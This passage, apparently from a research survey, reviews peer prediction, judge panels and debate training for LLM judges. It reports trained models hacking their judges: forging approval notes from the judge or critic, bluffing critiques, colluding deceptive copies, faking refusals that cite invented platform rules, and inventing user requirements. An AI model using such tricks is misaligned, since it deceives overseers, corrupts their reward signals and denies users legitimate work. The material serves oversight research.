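Real models have different training data and so different priors. The second theorem allows for this by assuming that every prior comes independently from the same population and that disagreement has limits. *I*₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's, and *L*₀ limits how far two priors can differ about the probability of an answer. With *n* participants, *m* experts and |*A*| possible answers, the theorem requires both *m* and *n* to be at least

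16(*I*₀ + *L*₀)/*ε* × log[(*I*₀ + *L*₀)/*ε* + |*A*|/*δ*]

Then, with probability 1 − *δ*, nobody can gain more than *ε* by being dishonest. The theorem covers a slightly different version of the method, which averages the experts' probabilities before taking the log.

These numbers are very large in practice. With *I*₀ + *L*₀ = 2, *ε* = 0.1, *δ* = 0.05 and four possible answers, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. The proof has *ε*² where the theorem has *ε*, which would raise the requirement further. An *ε* of 0.1 is also too loose for the example above, where the source loses only about 0.07 by lying. The formula gives a sufficient number of participants and experts. Far fewer may be enough, but only experiments can show that.

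### Small experts and large liars

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, without using the answer key for scoring. For the training experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then used DPO to train it on 120,000 pairs of answers, favouring the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. The answers came from four copies of the model, one of them told to deceive, and the only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge restored less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

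They also tested whether the scores could separate honest copies of a model from deceptive ones. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, ordinary judges did worse than random guessing, meaning that they were more likely to score the deceptive model higher. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the judge's size, and it generally worked better as the gap widened. In another test, on Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the larger models tended to get higher scores.

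Qiu and colleagues explain the advantage of a weak expert by comparing the expert to a juror who hears from an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so the informant's honesty makes little difference. A weak juror has to rely on the informant, so a false tip does much more damage to the prediction.

The method is less reliable on individual answers. Across 36 pairings of expert and participant models, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on between 44% and 81% of questions. When participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters answered without instructions to deceive, larger experts gave worse scores, while larger judges gave better ones:

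| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

(Correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct.)

With a 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers tended to get lower scores than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best, so developers still need some known answers. An expert that works on those questions may also fail on others. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Developers need the method least in mathematics, where a program can often check the answer.

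### Peers that agree for the wrong reason

Honest reporting is one of several equilibria. If every judge always says "sound", no source's report can improve the prediction, so every judge earns zero and none gains by changing alone. If every judge says "flawed" for sound answers and "sound" for flawed ones, and the expert has learned this, they earn as much as honest judges. The first theorem allows this tie because it only rules out equilibria where judges earn more than they would by being honest. An expert trained on ordinary text may favour the honest equilibrium, but this preference comes from its training, not the rewards.

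Judges can get far higher rewards for sharing a prejudice than for being honest. Suppose half of the answers are short, length has nothing to do with soundness, and every judge calls the short ones flawed. Each verdict then predicts the others perfectly and earns a reward of log (1/0.5), or 0.69, about 50 times the honest average in the example. If one judge instead ignored length and reported the merits, its verdicts would not help the expert predict the others, so it would earn zero at best. The rewards would therefore train the only impartial judge to adopt the prejudice.

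This does not contradict the first theorem, which assumes that each participant has a single piece of private information and concerns whether they report it. Real judges also know an answer's length, its style and how confident it sounds. In 2016 Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown proved that the problem is unavoidable whenever participants can coordinate on such a signal, one that takes little effort to observe. They also showed that randomly checking reports against a trusted evaluator's gave stronger incentives for honesty, and needed fewer checks, when used alone than when combined with a large class of peer-prediction methods.

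The method also fails if enough participants coordinate their lies. In one test with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and an expert of similar size, a lone deceptive copy scored lower than the honest copies, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored higher. With an expert of 0.36 billion parameters, a deceptive copy would on average have scored better by switching to honesty, even when three of the four were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues call for further research on collusion, which neither theorem covers.

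Language models can coordinate without exchanging messages. If one policy supplies all the participants' answers, each training update changes all of them at once. An equilibrium only means that no participant can gain by changing its answers alone, so it is little help in predicting what this training will favour. The participants may earn the highest joint reward by reporting whatever feature they can most easily agree on.

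### Asking whether two answers share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, keep the AI judge but change its question. Several models each respond to the same source, for example by summarising a document. The judge then reads two responses and decides whether they come from the same source or from different ones. The score is

share of same-source pairs recognised + share of different-source pairs recognised − 1

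A judge that recognises 80% of the first and 70% of the second gives a score of 0.5, while random guessing gives zero. The score estimates a form of mutual information based on total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Each model's reward is the sum of its scores with the others, and the judge's reward is the total of the models' rewards.

The guarantee is stronger than an equilibrium in that a model cannot raise its true score by distorting its own information, whatever the other models do. The method also works with any commercial model, whereas the expert in the 2026 method must supply probabilities for whole answers.

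Robertson and Koyejo chose a score that cannot exceed 1 because unlimited measures are hard to estimate safely. They prove that, in the worst case, the largest amount of ordinary mutual information anyone can reliably certify from *N* pairs grows only with the logarithm of *N*, so each further unit takes about 65% more pairs. For the bounded score, the same limit rules out almost none of the range from 0 to 1.

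The experiments altered responses to mislead the judge and measured how often a pair of faithful responses outscored a pair containing a problematic one. Under these attacks, the faithful pair scored higher 70–77% of the time with the new question, compared with 54–67% when the judge rated quality directly and 50% expected by chance.

Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that the guarantee fails if models add overlap unrelated to quality. Suppose two models begin every summary by copying the document's title. The judge can then match the pairs perfectly, even if the rest of each summary is useless. Robertson and Koyejo therefore treat the score as a measure of preserved information, not of quality in general. Unlike a reward for simple agreement, the score does not rise when models use the same style for every source, because that style appears in the mismatched pairs too.

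### How many judges is a panel worth?

Developers more often combine judges by letting them vote. Voting helps because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If each judge's error has variance *v*, and any two judges' errors have correlation *r*, the variance of the panel's average is

(*v*/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

A panel of *k* independent judges would have variance *v*/*k*. Setting the two equal shows that *n* correlated judges are worth

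*k* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent ones.

| Correlation of errors | Three judges | Seven judges | Unlimited judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 7 | No limit |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 2.50 | 3.33 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

In July 2026 Yang and colleagues measured these correlations on LLMBar by asking the same judge for several verdicts, with enough randomness for them to vary. The correlation was 0.944–0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.664–0.706 for the MiniMax judges. Seven votes from one Qwen3 judge are therefore equivalent to at most 1.05 independent votes, and seven from a MiniMax judge to about 1.3 to 1.4.

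The smallest Qwen3 judge was right in 46.3% of cases with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Independent votes would not have helped, because voting strengthens whichever tendency most judges share. If five independent judges were each right 46.3% of the time, their majority would be right only 43% of the time. If each were right 60% of the time, the majority would be right 68% of the time.

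A panel of different models should do better, since they have different weights and often different training data, but the gains so far have been small. Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested all ten possible panels of three from their five best small judges. The best panel was right in 89.61% of cases and the best single judge in 89.55%, although the panel needed three times as many verdicts. These judges had the reference answer in front of them, so the experiment is weak evidence about cases where nobody knows it.

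Judges can share errors even when they work in very different ways. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (October 2026) compared three LLM judges from different companies with Jev, a typed decision model of the kind described earlier. They picked 84 cases in which Jev was most confident and its verdict differed from the human label. The LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. With Perplexity's Decider in place of Jev, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. No panel that took the judges' median verdict reliably beat the most accurate single judge.

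Some of the verdicts counted as shared errors may not be errors. Among cases rated by several people, most of Jev's confident mistakes were on those where the raters disagreed. The human raters may also have followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions. But on the criteria with graded levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Peer prediction goes wrong in this situation because it would reward the judges for matching their peers, whether or not their verdicts were right.

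The formula for a panel's value also omits any bias that all its members share. If every judge favours long answers by the same amount, the average of a thousand judges favours them by that amount too. To reduce the bias, a developer has to add judges with the opposite bias or correct the judges individually.

### A judge that reads the other verdicts

A meta-judge reads the verdicts and reasons of several judges, then picks one or writes its own. In principle it can do better than a vote, because it can side with a well-argued minority. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested whether it is also less biased. They measured how often the final verdict stayed the same when they swapped the answers, padded one, or claimed that most people preferred one.

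Overall, meta-judges were slightly less consistent than single judges, usually by no more than 2 percentage points, but they were more consistent when the order of the answers was swapped. On one set of questions, GPT-4o mini kept 79.3% of its verdicts after a swap when it judged alone, and 85.4% when it first read the verdicts of four judges. A pool of two judges was generally too small to help.

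A larger pool could also reduce one bias while increasing another. On the same questions, DeepSeek-V3's consistency after a swap rose from 80.9% to 83.8% when it chose among four judges' verdicts. But when the prompt claimed that most people preferred one answer, it kept only 63.8% of its verdicts, down from 68.8% alone. Every judge in the pool had read the same claim, so the claim had already influenced the verdicts DeepSeek-V3 received.

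Ma and colleagues then added a judge whose design removes all order bias. This made little difference, and meta-judges that had to pick a verdict did not favour the unbiased judge's. A meta-judge has to recognise which verdict is impartial, which can be as hard as judging the case itself.

### When the judges are also contestants

In the medical study described earlier, eight models ranked one another's answers and their own. If the model with the best average rank won a prize, each model could improve its chances by ranking its own answer first. Excluding self-rankings would not be enough, because a model could still rank its strongest rival's answer last.

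Economists and computer scientists call a selection rule impartial if no contestant's vote can affect that contestant's own chance of winning. This formalises the old principle that nobody should judge their own cause. Noga Alon and colleagues analysed one such rule in 2011. To apply it to AI models, a developer would toss a coin for each model to make it a voter or a candidate, and the candidate with the most votes from the voters would win. Voters cannot win and candidates' votes do not count, so no model can improve its own chance of winning by voting dishonestly.

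The drawback is that the best model may not be a candidate. Suppose each model can approve of any of the others, and the most popular one has *d* approvals. It becomes a candidate half of the time, and when it does, half of its supporters are voters on average. The winner therefore has at least *d*/4 approvals on average. Felix Fischer and Max Klimm later found an impartial lottery that raises this guaranteed average to *d*/2, which is the best possible.

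Alon and colleagues also proved that no impartial rule can offer such a guarantee without using chance. Suppose models A and B approve of each other and nobody else votes. A rule that respects the votes and doesn't use chance has to pick one of them, say A. If B then withdraws its approval of A, B still loses, because its own vote cannot affect whether it wins. But B is now the only model with any approval, and the rule picks either a model with none or nobody.

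Ron Holzman and Hervé Moulin published a related proof in 2013 about contests in which everyone nominates exactly one other contestant. No impartial rule can guarantee both that a contestant nominated by all the others wins and that a contestant with no nominations loses.

Impartial selection removes a reason to vote dishonestly without giving voters a reason to vote carefully. A voter cannot win whatever it does, so if winning is the only reward, training gets no useful signal about the quality of its votes.

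The rule also protects only against a contestant voting to help itself win. If one company enters two models, the coin tosses can make one a voter and the other a candidate, and the voter may then favour the candidate from its own company. Tossing one coin per company prevents this, because a company's models then all become voters or all become candidates. But if a model was trained on answers from another company's model, as the student models in the preference-leakage experiments were, this helps only if the developer knows about the connection.

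## What happens to a fixed judge when models are trained to win its verdict?

A fixed judge can, in effect, come to favour one side, because training makes whatever the judge rewards more common, including what it rewards by mistake.

In a simplified example, a policy solves mathematics problems. At first, 60% of its solutions are correct, 39% are ordinary wrong ones, and 1% are wrong but include a fake note of approval from the judge. The judge accepts 90% of correct solutions, 20% of ordinary wrong ones and 95% of those with the fake note. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of solution by its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

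| Rounds of training | Correct solutions | Fake notes | Average reward | Verdicts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 1% | 0.63 | 85% |
| 10 | 97% | 3% | 0.90 | 88% |
| 76 | 50% | 50% | 0.93 | 47% |
| 150 | 2% | 98% | 0.95 | 7% |

For the first ten rounds, training works as intended because ordinary wrong solutions receive so little reward that they disappear. After that, the policy can raise its reward only by replacing correct solutions with fake notes, which the judge accepts slightly more often. The reward rises by less than 0.05 while nearly all the correct solutions disappear. A test of this judge before training would have shown 85% accuracy.

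### Google DeepMind's debate experiment

Earlier researchers assigned sides to the debaters they trained. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported in 2024 that judges became more accurate when debaters trained against copies of themselves. Their debaters argued over two answers to a reading question, and each had an even chance of being assigned the wrong one. Because the debaters didn't choose their answers, this design can't show whether training leads a model to choose better ones.

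In the debates described earlier, Kenton and colleagues let Alice choose her own answer, and Bob, the critic, earned 1 − *r* when she earned *r*. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The researchers held back half of the problems for testing. They used the answer key only to measure results, except in the run with verifiable rewards.

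| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The gain is only two percentage points, and its size is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

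The larger difference came after the peak, when accuracy fell without a critic but levelled off with one. This matters most on tasks with no answer key, where a developer can't see when to stop training. Debate was slower, partly because only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions and the researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

To track the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guesses. If the judge accepts *TP* correct solutions and *FP* wrong ones, and rejects *TN* wrong solutions and *FN* correct ones, then

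MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

Suppose 75 solutions in 100 are correct, and a judge accepts 70 of those and 15 of the 25 wrong ones. It is right 80% of the time, but its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is only 0.40 because it accepts most of the wrong solutions. The fixed judge's measured MCC fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one. MCC alone doesn't show which side the errors favour, so a test of impartiality also needs the rates at which the judge accepts wrong solutions and rejects correct ones.

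### How Alice won without a critic

In the runs without a critic, Alice learned to write comments as if they came from the judge or from Bob, who was not taking part. About 90% of her solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. She also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on unproven shortcuts and sometimes declared that the problem itself was flawed.

In one published example, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a pile in order, and a secretary always types the top one. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first, so the order depends only on which of letters 1 to 7 remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it after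 typing some of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and the total over all possible sets of remaining letters is 704. Alice also wrote that "Bob can't find flaws" and that a judge would find the logic clean. The real judge repeated her argument and accepted 128.

The judge's weights stayed fixed, but its explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial, because Alice had learned to write solutions that drew less scrutiny.

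The policy's tricks also worked on problems outside its training set. It earned much more reward on training problems than on held-out ones when an answer key supplied the reward, but the gap was much smaller when the judge did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weakness varies little from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skill depends more on the question. If so, a policy could learn a trick on a few problems and then use it in every dispute the same judge decides.

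### What the critic learned

Alice did not develop these hacks when the game included a critic, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The obvious explanation is that Bob would have exposed a fake note, though the researchers say they do not fully understand which hacks debate prevents or why.

Some of Bob's critiques were what a developer would want. In one problem, Alice had to find the smallest value of an expression, and she calculated it at a boundary that no permitted numbers can reach. Bob explained this in fewer than 100 words, and the judge ruled against her. He also learned to complain about the wording of problems, for example by asking whether the numbers had to be real. These complaints won some of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

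Bob was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, and his prompt described misleading the judge as a failure of his role. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and he ended up behaving just like a Bob prompted to attack. When Alice is right, an honest concession helps her win all eight votes and earns Bob nothing, while a quibble that wins one vote earns him 0.125.

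Training also overrode an instruction to be dishonest. In other runs, the researchers told Alice to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first Alice obeyed, though not always smoothly. One solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". By the end of training, Alice was ignoring the instruction, and peak accuracy was similar to that reached with the ordinary prompt. Solving the problem was easier than winning with a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct than one merely instructed to do so.

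### When the judge is weaker still

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its explanation to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems by itself. Without a critic, Alice hacked this judge sooner. A critique slowed the decline, and a reply from Alice slowed it further. Training with the weakened judge and all three turns produced a policy nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and two turns. A third turn didn't help the normal judge, apparently because the critique was enough to keep its verdicts steady.

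With the weakened judge, Bob mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the problem. In the three-turn debates, where Alice could reply, she used bold type, capital letters and accusations. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics in these debates than in those without a reply, so a reply can help a weak judge even when neither side argues well.

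Alice could also remain accurate against a dishonest opponent. When the prompts told both debaters to mislead the weakened judge, Bob kept inventing errors throughout training and the verdicts got worse, but Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as with ordinary prompts.

### A judge that learns nothing but rejects more and more

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a concurrent one, in which errors favoured the critic instead. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, played both the proposer and the critic, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the fixed judge. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a benchmark of competition questions. In the longer version of the debate, the proposer and critic each took two turns, and the critic spoke last.

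The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose throughout training and ended between the results for training without a critic and training with an answer key. But after the first 50 steps of the longer debate, the judge's verdicts became far less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The critic had learned to use harsh, emotional language to call every proposal inadequate, usually complaining that the proof was incomplete. In some debates it first agreed with the proposal, then called it incorrect in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

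The researchers repeated the training with Qwen itself as the judge. This judge classified proposals almost perfectly at the start. It too began to reject correct ones, but more slowly and less often. A stronger judge seems to delay the problem without removing it.

Proposals could improve while the verdicts on them got worse because the proposer's training compares attempts at the same problem with one another, and correct attempts can still get more reward on average than wrong ones. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct proposals and 30% of wrong ones, and after the critic's training accepts 20% and 5%. Most correct proposals now lose, but a correct one still gets 0.15 more reward on average than a wrong one, down from 0.60. Training therefore keeps pushing the proposer towards correct answers, but with a weaker signal. If the judge rejected everything, the signal would disappear.

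A proposer can therefore still learn something useful from a badly partial judge. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who discards the critic after training, but it wouldn't help a person or company whose correct answer lost because the other side spoke last.

The published curves come from one training run, with one random seed, for each set-up. That is enough to show that this failure can happen, and the transcripts show how the critic caused it, but it isn't enough to establish how often the failure occurs or how much better debate is than training without a critic. The researchers had also spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the version without a critic, which may have helped debate. They didn't run the same debate with the speakers in a different order to test the effect of having the last turn.

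### Why the two experiments differ

| | Google DeepMind | Qwen experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Fixed judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model |
| Problems | The policy still had much to learn | The policy could already solve most of them |
| Longest critique | 50, 100 or 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
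| Last speaker | Critic; Alice in the three-turn version | Critic |
| Judge during training | Verdicts stayed fairly steady | Rejected more correct answers |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. Qwen had nearly mastered its problems before training began, and they think this is why the other team limited how long Qwen could reason. A critic that attacks only real mistakes can win at most 25 debates in 100 when 75 of the solutions are correct, but at most five when 95 are correct. In the second case, nearly all of a critic's possible gains come from bluffing.

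The word limit is probably at least as important, and the evidence for this comes from within one experiment. In preliminary runs without a limit, DeepMind's critic wrote longer and longer critiques, exploited the judge's length bias and soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that Alice's accuracy collapsed.

The judges' abilities may matter too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that untrained debates beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. Both teams changed the judge between training runs, and Google DeepMind also compared word limits. Neither team tested every difference separately, so which differences matter most is still a matter of judgment.

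### Why a neutral judge can favour the critic's seat

Even if a judge has no preference between the parties, the rules can give one of them an easier job. Alice has to write a solution before she knows what Bob will attack. Bob chooses his attack after reading her solution and never has to offer his own answer.

Suppose the judge resists bluffs quite well, and any given type of bluff works on only 5% of correct solutions. If Bob knows one type, he wins 5% of the debates that Alice should win. If he knows ten types that work independently, and has learned to recognise which of them will succeed against the solution in front of him, he wins

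1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

of them. This is an upper limit, because a real critic will not always pick the right bluff. But Alice has no equivalent choice, since her solution has to withstand all ten. If she can reply, she can answer the bluff that Bob used. If Bob then speaks again, he can introduce one that she will never get to answer.

Kenton and colleagues see some benefit in Bob's advantage, because it forces Alice to write a solution that is convincing against any attack. One policy played both debaters in both experiments, so no model lost overall from the unequal roles. Fairness between parties becomes a problem when one company's model always proposes and another's always criticises. Having each model play both roles equally often would balance the advantage, though individual verdicts would still go wrong.

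### Restraining the critic

Word limits are the only restraint that has worked in a full debate-training experiment so far. Kenton and colleagues regard hacking of the judge as the default result of debate training when nothing restricts the players. They reduced the reward for critiques that exceeded the word limit, in proportion to the excess. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar accuracy, although at 150 words one of the players, Bob, became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. Some real mistakes take more than 150 words to explain, so a critic may have to let them pass.

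The Qwen researchers suggest having both sides write their final statements at the same time, so that neither can save an accusation until the other cannot reply. The critic would still keep part of its advantage, because it would have seen the solution before writing its first attack.

They also suggest a large penalty whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. Suppose a bluff wins 10% of debates, and the judge recognises 30% of bluffs once the proposer has pointed them out. Bluffing then lowers the critic's expected reward if the penalty is more than a third of the value of a win. But the proposer gains by calling every critique spurious, and the judge that must decide whether it is right is the same one the critic has been fooling. If the judge also misclassifies some honest critiques, a large penalty will teach the critic to stay silent about real errors.

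The judge could also solve the problem before reading the solution, as GPT-4 did successfully in the bookshop example. This protects the judge from persuasion whenever it can solve the problem alone. DeepMind's judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems alone, and developers need help from debate mainly on the rest.

Kenton and colleagues tried several changes that failed. Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it chose sped up hacking, because the judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and made the later decline worse. Preliminary debates that allowed draws, or used a critic that was not trained, did no better than having no critic.

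The last of these results conflicts with an experiment by Arcadia Alignment, a research group that imitates training by selection instead of changing a model's weights. The researchers drew 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, all from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a weaker judge scored every pair. They then calculated what would happen if the proposer submitted the best-scoring of *n* solutions drawn at random from its 50, and the critic the most damaging of *m* critiques. In such a pool, the chance of submitting the solution ranked *k*th from the bottom is

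(*k*/50)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/50)ⁿ

so the top solution has a 2% chance with one draw and about 18% with ten.

On programming problems, picking the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding an unselected critique reversed this. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no reliable further difference, so a fixed critic seemed to be enough.

The two findings may be compatible. Picking from 50 existing solutions can't produce a trick that the model almost never writes, but a long training run can build one up gradually. With enough training, a policy may also learn what a fixed critic misses, as well as what the judge misses. Arcadia Alignment's main experiment tested only 28 selected questions across three domains, with a judge that gave its verdict without reasoning, and Arcadia does not regard the result on critics as conclusive.

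More elaborate rules do not guarantee that models will learn anything. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small models on a protocol with stronger theoretical guarantees, but the main debater barely changed during training. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the protocol would work with more capable models.

### Judges that reason before they score

DeepMind's judge reasoned before each verdict, and Alice still fooled it. Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether reasoning protects a judge, using general requests with no answer key. Their judges had learned to match gpt-oss-120b's scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. They then had gpt-oss-120b score the policies trained on each kind of judge.

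Every policy trained on a judge without reasoning ended up hacking it. Many reached the top score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using a larger judge only delayed the hacking. Penalizing the policy for moving too far from its original version did not prevent it, and neither did giving the judge criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each request.

Policies trained on the reasoning judges also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b. Their scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply. One policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, earned its high scores by tricking the judge. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, it refused, claiming that platform rules forbade it to write text. It then added a false end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule banning that exact request. The researchers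 found the same strategy in all 100 examples they inspected. Their judging prompt already contained rules against such tricks, and changing it further did not help.

Ordinary testing did not predict what happened when models were trained against these judges. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the largest judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a much smaller reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet training against the non-reasoning judge produced worse answers by gpt-oss-120b's standard, while training against the reasoning judge produced answers that deceived gpt-oss-120b.

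How the reasoning judges were trained seems to have mattered. They were first trained to copy gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. When the researchers skipped that stage, the smaller judge's agreement fell only to 85.1, but policies trained with it could no longer get favourable verdicts from gpt-oss-120b. One possible explanation, which the experiment does not establish, is that a judge that copies another's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit the copy can also exploit the original.

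The tricks also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a standard baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on a set of hard prompts.

Another policy, trained on a judge that compares two answers, scored 90.8% and 86.2%. In its answers, it made up extra requirements, presented them as the user's, and met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real and marked down the competing answer for ignoring them.

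This complicates Kenton and colleagues' proposal for extending debate to tasks without an answer key. They suggest training with small models and using a stronger judge, kept out of training, in place of the ground truth. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the verdicts of both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 would have indicated success despite the deception.

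## Can debate reach the right verdict before a biased judge?

The critics in those training runs learned to bluff because bluffing won. When Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, they argued that lying should not help a debater win if both sides play as well as possible, because it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Their argument assumes that the judge can recognise a refutation.

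### Why a lie should lose

Suppose a judge can add only two numbers at a time and has to rule on the sum of 3, 9, 4, 7, 6, 2, 8 and 5. The true sum is 44, but Alice claims 46. The rules make her split the list in half and state a total for each half. The judge will notice if her two totals don't add up to 46, so she says 23 and 23. The first total is right, but the second half adds up to 21. Bob challenges it, and Alice has to split again. She says that 6 and 2 make 8, and that 8 and 5 make 15. Bob challenges the 15, the judge adds 8 and 5 and gets 13, and Alice loses.

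Alice could have hidden the mistake elsewhere, but if her totals add up to a false sum, at least one of them must be false too. Bob can therefore follow the mistake down to a sum the judge can do. If Alice had claimed 44, he could not have won a challenge. Both can work this out in advance, so honesty is Alice's best strategy. The judge has to do three small additions for eight numbers and 20 for a million.

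Irving and colleagues proved a general version using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computation they require. A judge limited to quick checks can verify answers to problems in the class NP by reading one written proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a larger class.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. The debaters could select pixels but not alter them, so the evidence was always genuine.

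In the proof, the judge follows the rules, gets the last small question right and ignores everything else the debaters write. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey, 2019) describes what debaters might do if the judge doesn't behave this way. A debater could find the equivalent of a software bug in a human judge, or resort to bribes and threats. A losing debater might also complicate the debate on purpose, since making the verdict unpredictable gives them some chance of winning.

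A judge can also overlook a good refutation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examines 12 debates about logic puzzles in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, as judge, picked the wrong side. In 11 of them the judge made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument.

### Which instruction should the judge follow?

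Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued that telling a human judge to rule for whichever side is more likely to be right gives debaters poor incentives both early and late in training.

Consider Alice's decision to show her subtotals. Early in training, suppose half of her answers are right and Bob catches only 10% of the wrong ones. If she gives subtotals and Bob doesn't refute them, the probability that her answer is right is

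0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

The judge would have given Alice's answer a probability of 0.50 without any support, so she gains very little by supporting it. Suppose that late in training she is right 99% of the time. A judge who knows this will believe her without seeing any subtotals, and giving them can raise the judge's probability by at most one percentage point. The equilibrium argument requires Alice to show her working, but a judge who just estimates the truth never gives her much reason to.

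Other instructions to the judge also have problems. A judge could treat every claim as true until somebody refutes it, as judges of school debates often do, but this favours whoever speaks last. A judge could instead rule against the first debater to say something visibly false. Alice's best strategy is then to say "46" and refuse to explain, because the judge cannot check a bare total.

Paul Christiano replied with an instruction for the judge that depends on how much of the debate is left. When no turns remain, the judge picks the most likely answer. When turns remain and nobody has challenged a claim, the judge assumes that the debater who made it could have defended it in a shorter debate. If somebody challenges a claim, the debate moves to that claim, and the outcome there decides the whole debate.

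At equilibrium this assumption is roughly right, because a false claim would have drawn a challenge. Early in training it is badly wrong. In the example, 90% of Alice's wrong answers survive, and the judge would accept them all. Right answers still win slightly more often than wrong ones, so training favors them, but only weakly. Christiano acknowledged that the assumption fails at the start, but did not think this was a major obstacle in practice. His team at OpenAI was then running trials with human debaters, and *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* gives their target as more than 90% correct verdicts, in at most ten minutes each.

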